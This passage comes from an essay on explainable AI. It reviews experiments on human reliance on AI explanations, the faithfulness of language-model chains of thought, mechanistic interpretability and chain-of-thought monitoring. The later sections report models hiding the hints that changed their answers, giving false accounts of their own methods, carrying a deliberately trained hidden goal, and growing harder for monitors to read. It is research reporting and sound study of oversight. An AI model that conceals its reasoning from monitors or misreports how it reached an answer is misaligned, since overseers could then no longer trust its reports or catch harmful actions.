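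Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and the system's confidence in it, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a persuasive phrase. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

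On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the system scored 84%. Together they scored 89% without explanations and 88% when the system highlighted the words behind its answer. On all three tasks, people working with the system did better than either did alone, a result called complementary performance. However, explanations did not significantly improve scores compared with showing the system's confidence score.

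The average combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the system less for books because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

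They also tried a version that gave reasons for the second most likely answer as well when the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Doubting a recommendation improves accuracy only if the person can then work out the right answer.

### Making people think first

Buçinca suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the system's competence. Medicine has techniques for interrupting such habits, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea in an experiment in which 199 people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement.

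Some people saw the simulated system's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide on their own first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | People had to decide, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

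The delays reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But on the questions the system got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Their overall score barely changed, which suggests that they also rejected more good suggestions. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Participants found these versions more complex to use.

Every version with AI included an explanation, so the experiment tested whether making people stop and think helped, but could not show whether the explanations did.

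### Making answers cheaper to check

People may have a sensible reason for not examining explanations, since the effort can outweigh the gain. Suppose a correct answer pays 50 cents and a system is right 80% of the time. Someone who always agrees with it earns 40 cents per question on average. Someone who checks every answer perfectly earns 50 cents, so checking is worthwhile only if they value the effort at less than 10 cents. If a correct answer pays 1 cent, that limit drops to a fifth of a cent.

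Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of reasoning in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated system recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, and whenever the system was wrong, the path went through a wall.

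In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. People could solve a small maze without it. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, the highlighted path reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, and tracing it was far easier than searching for a path. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, presumably because they took too long to follow. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

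In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong recommendation. So overreliance can be avoided, although 15 people are too few to show that this design would always eliminate it.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations because the researchers gave every wrong answer a visible fault. By contrast, a credit model's list of important features may look much the same whether its prediction that someone will default is right or wrong.

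### Clinicians and biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether image-based explanations help clinicians recognise a biased model. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to the medical magazine *The Hospitalist*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

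In one study, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level when they used a standard AI model with explanations. Systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023).

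The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations even highlighted the biased models' use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The finding that clinicians could still be fooled goes against the DARPA programme's summary of its user studies, which reported that explanations were more helpful when the system was wrong. The clinicians were answering a survey, with no patient at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

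Other medical experiments also provide little evidence that explanations improve decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* does report a benefit from explanations. However, the experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so explanations that simply encouraged agreement would have produced the same benefit.

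### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest pooled analysis of decision aids like these. It combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people average 70% alone, with a spread of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means they average about 76.4% with help.

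On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64. However, they did worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone, with a g of −0.23. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference to either result.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered far more. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, so they would have done better to let it decide. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

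Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and instead study how to divide work between people and AI. That may go too far, because an average effect near zero can include explanations that help with some tasks and harm performance on others. They acknowledged that they had too few experiments to detect such differences.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, looks more favourable to explanations. AI agents searched for and analysed experiments on people working with generative AI, and 420 papers qualified. People gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, when the AI provided an explanation. But the analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about credit scores. It also compared different experiments, so something else about those with explanations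 may account for the difference. Explanations could also produce a larger gain over people working alone merely by making people agree more often with an AI that was better than they were.

### When people can check the answer

The leading account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. A highlighted path lets people check the solution to a maze, and a passage from a trusted source lets them check the answer to a factual question. A list of important features usually doesn't let people verify an answer, because it describes how the model reached the answer but doesn't show whether it is right.

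Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 24 of them, it did not. People and the AI together did better than either alone (complementary performance) in only 3 of those 24, and in all 3 they also did so without explanations. In the other 5 results, where people could verify the answer, there was complementary performance.

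This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted experiments whose results were already known, and the 5 successes all involved mazes or answering questions. If they are right, an explanation's faithfulness matters much less for helping people decide than for debugging. A path through a maze is useful even if the system found the exit in some other way. Lenders and judges have a harder problem because nobody can verify at the time whether an applicant will repay or a released prisoner will be arrested again. An explanation might still help a loan officer check one of the facts behind a score, such as the length of the applicant's credit history.

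Some experiments fit the account less well. In Buçinca's first study, the system listed bacon and avocado for a plate of beets and apples. Fok and Weld class the explanations in that study as unverifiable, but anyone could have compared the list with the photograph. People still often accepted the wrong answer. Vasconcelos's work suggests they did so because comparing the list with the photograph took about as much effort as judging the meal without help. To help, an explanation therefore has to make checking considerably easier than doing the task, and the person needs a reason to check.

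The book reviews are a different kind of exception. Explanations still helped when the system was wrong, even though highlighted words do not prove that a review is positive. People could check those answers by reading the review, so the highlights may have added little.

The clinicians' results fit the account, but they undermine the more modest hope that people will reject advice once an explanation reveals bad reasoning. A clinician who saw that a model was using bone density to diagnose pneumonia had reason to distrust the diagnosis. But the patient might still have had pneumonia, and the explanation gave the clinician no way to check.

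## Explaining language models, 2022 to 2026

The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could not question the explanations they saw. Since late 2022, when chatbots built on large language models reached the public, users have been able to type "why?" after any answer, get a reply in fluent English, and then ask for more detail or simpler words. Moore and Swartout had to design a system specially to respond sensibly to "Huh?", but chatbots do so routinely.

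Such a reply is a self-explanation, the model's own written account of how it reached an answer. Many newer models, called reasoning models, also write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length in this text.

### Why the words are not a trace

MYCIN's HOW command looked up a record of the rules the program had applied, but a language model has no such record. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by running everything written so far through its network and choosing a likely next token. If a lender asks a model why it recommended refusing an applicant, the model produces its reply in the same way. The reply will probably resemble the reasons lenders give in the training text, and no step checks it against the computation that produced the recommendation. Canned text had a similar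 weakness, since nothing ensured that a programmer's sentences matched the code they described.

A chain of thought is related to the answer in a different way:

- Self-explanation after the fact: question → answer → explanation
- Chain of thought: question → reasoning → answer

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, it uses that text as input to the answer, so the text can be part of the computation. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Even reasoning written first is an incomplete record, because much of what the network computes to produce each word never appears in the text. The model may also have been likely to give the same answer from the start, in which case the written steps only justify it.

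Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model relies on its reasoning steps by cutting them short or inserting mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on the steps. Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on them varied a lot from task to task.

### Planting a hint

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used another test, which later researchers adapted for reasoning models:

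1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to C, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

If a hint changes a model's answer to 40 out of 100 questions, and the hint appears in its reasoning for 10 of those 40, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 questions. Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as a suggestion from a supposed expert influenced the models of the time without appearing in their reasoning.

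Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length was not a sign of completeness. In another part of the study, reinforcement learning made models use the hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

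Those two models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. Young gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint in 39.7% of the answers that hints changed, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their final answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most details. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will often miss that a hint influenced it.

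The exact percentages deserve some caution because they vary with the method of judging faithfulness and the kind of hint. Young applied three methods to the same cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention does not prove the hint had any influence. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to consider C more closely and then write a sound argument for it. The argument may accurately describe the model's later reasoning and omit only the opinion that prompted it.

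This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning false. It is less convincing as a defence of the explanation, which leaves out the factor that changed the answer. A US lender that left such a factor out of a refusal letter would probably have omitted a principal reason.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint tests can show that an explanation left something out, but not how the model reached its answer. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

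Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. The method then has four main steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record which features are active. Add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
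2. Calculate how strongly each feature drives the others and the output. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
3. Remove the minor parts of the graph, and group related features by hand.
4. Return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One worked out the rough size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5, as if the model had memorised a table of one-digit sums. The two paths then combined to produce the model's answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

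The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the answer 95 in this longer exchange, they found the same features for rough size and last digit as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted the network until its predictions were right. Nothing in that process required it to use a method that people use or describe.

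The model's explanation is correct arithmetic, and anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95. In this respect it resembles REX's reconstructed explanations. The model's explanation would be much less useful to a developer trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong, because the developer might look for a fault in a carrying step that the graph does not contain.

There is also evidence that the last-digit features do what their labels suggest. The "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is its number plus 1959, so the year is again 36 plus a number ending in 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

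A language model's written reasoning is sometimes accurate, but inaccurate reasoning can look just as careful to a reader. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched the features inside it. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, producing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

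These examples were chosen because they worked. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and later models may well add differently. Still, the addition example shows that a capable model can give a fluent and sensible but incorrect account of its own method.

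### Monitoring the chain of thought

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that carry out long tasks, and they want to catch an agent that is about to do something harmful. Even an incomplete chain of thought can help, because it only has to contain signs of trouble, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called monitoring the chain of thought imperfect but promising, and warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that this monitoring can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

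For a while, the evidence on monitoring models' chains of thought was fairly encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their chains of thought when told to do so. This suggested that they might also be bad at hiding things from a monitor.

The outlook had worsened by November, when OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The paper examined two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training also did better without written reasoning, as did models with some newer network designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI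 called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

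The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This training made monitoring easier both in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to read and in models whose reasoning was intact. It is unclear whether the method works for the largest commercial models, and whether their developers will adopt it.

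### What readers take from the explanations

Most people who read a language model's reasons are trying to decide whether to believe its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well the reasons help with this. A model answered a question, and the researchers recorded the probability it had assigned to its answer. The model then wrote an explanation. Participants, 301 in all, saw the question and the explanation but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

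The table shows how well each set of ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC as in the pneumonia studies. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Model's own probability | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

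In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations (about 115 words for GPT-3.5, compared with 34 for short ones) made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure".

The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's probability. With these responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. But they did not answer the multiple-choice questions any better themselves, because few knew enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Bansal and colleagues had found the same limit with low-confidence recommendations.

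*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, which is consistent with the idea that explanations help mainly when people can check the answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation.

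Readers often fail to notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's moral judgement of it with step-by-step reasoning. In some cases they had removed a step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
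|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |

Since 15.5% of people reported an error even in sound reasoning, probably fewer than 39.4% had noticed the missing step. Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report errors but didn't noticeably change their trust in the model. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common kind of error in the ordinary output of six models. The hint tests detect omissions that are even harder to notice, because an argument can seem complete without mentioning the professor.

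*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations on people who could not verify the model's answers. Chains of thought and explanations written after the answer both made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Only one of the formats tested, which the paper calls a dual explanation, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time, and divided 80 people into four groups.

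| What people saw | Correct answers | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and a human expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its correct advice and corrected more of its wrong advice, as appropriate reliance requires. They were the only group to outperform the AI working alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Each group had only 20 people.

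The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people had to infer a missing panel from a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation barely changed their accuracy, which was 48.8%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The difference between the tasks fits Fok and Weld's account fairly well, because readers can compare a written argument with the text of a logic question more easily than they can compare a verbal description with a pattern of shapes. Neither experiment required the explanations to be faithful.

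### Mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI

The study of 36 + 59 belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Much of the early work used very small networks. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) cites one, analyzed by Nanda and colleagues, that added numbers by representing them as rotations around a circle. With ten positions on the circle, each step is 36 degrees. Adding 5 and 7 means turning 180 degrees and then 252, a total of 432. That is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which lands on 2, the last digit of 12.

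This research arguably continues explainable AI with different methods. Lindsey and colleagues' substitute network is a surrogate, like a TREPAN tree or LIME's linear model, and it is local because they fit the error terms to one prompt. An attribution graph extends feature attribution from the inputs to the steps in between. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus were already making pictures of what a network's layers respond to, and one of DARPA's teams labelled neurons with concepts such as wheels. The central worry is still that an explanation may not match the model. Lindsey and colleagues use the term "mechanistic unfaithfulness" for cases where the graph contains a chain of steps that the original model does not.

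The argument that mechanistic interpretability is a break from earlier explainable AI starts with what the methods explain. Most post hoc methods explain how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, while mechanistic interpretability tries to find how the model computes those outputs. For example, integrated gradients could not distinguish a network that adds by carrying the 1 from one that combines an estimate of the sum's rough size with its last digit, if the two always gave the same outputs.

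The two fields also have different audiences. DARPA wanted explanations for analysts and operators, and European judges want them for people refused a phone contract, while attribution graphs are for researchers. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology and their tools to a microscope, and describe the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has not yet settled on its basic concepts. Anthropic presents the research mainly as a way to check whether a model is aligned with human values. Psychologists and lawyers, who did much to shape explainable AI, have so far had little part in this research.

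Most of the tools used to explain language models clearly derive from earlier ones, but the aims have changed. Researchers can regard a mechanism as explained once they can predict what happens when they alter it, even if nobody outside the laboratory could follow the explanation.

By late 2026, mechanistic interpretability had contributed more to debugging than to the other three aims of explainable AI. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes how Quirke and Barez analysed a small network that added five-digit numbers and showed that it failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through one digit after another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers traced one cause of invented facts. The model declines by default to answer questions about people it has no information on, but a feature for familiar names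 can switch that default off by mistake. By activating this feature themselves, the researchers got the model to claim that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess. They also trained a version of Claude to have a hidden goal and found features for that goal. As with Davis's deleted rule, knowing that there was a fault to find made the task easier.

Methods that look inside the network could help people decide whether to trust a model by providing evidence that does not depend on what the model writes, which self-explanations cannot do. Developers were making limited use of these methods. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for its model Astra, notes that Astra's chain of thought was less informative about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. According to the commentary, OpenAI was not using any methods that look inside the network as a backup,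 though it was investing in alternatives.

Research into the inner workings of language models has shown little sign yet of contributing to legal compliance or effective use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, which is too slow for a doctor or loan officer making a decision. A graph of features also would not be the concise and intelligible explanation that the CJEU requires. A lender that used a language model to assess applications would still have to give the true reasons for a refusal, and it could not establish them from the model's own account. The lender could learn more by changing one fact in the application, such as the length of the credit history, and running the model again.
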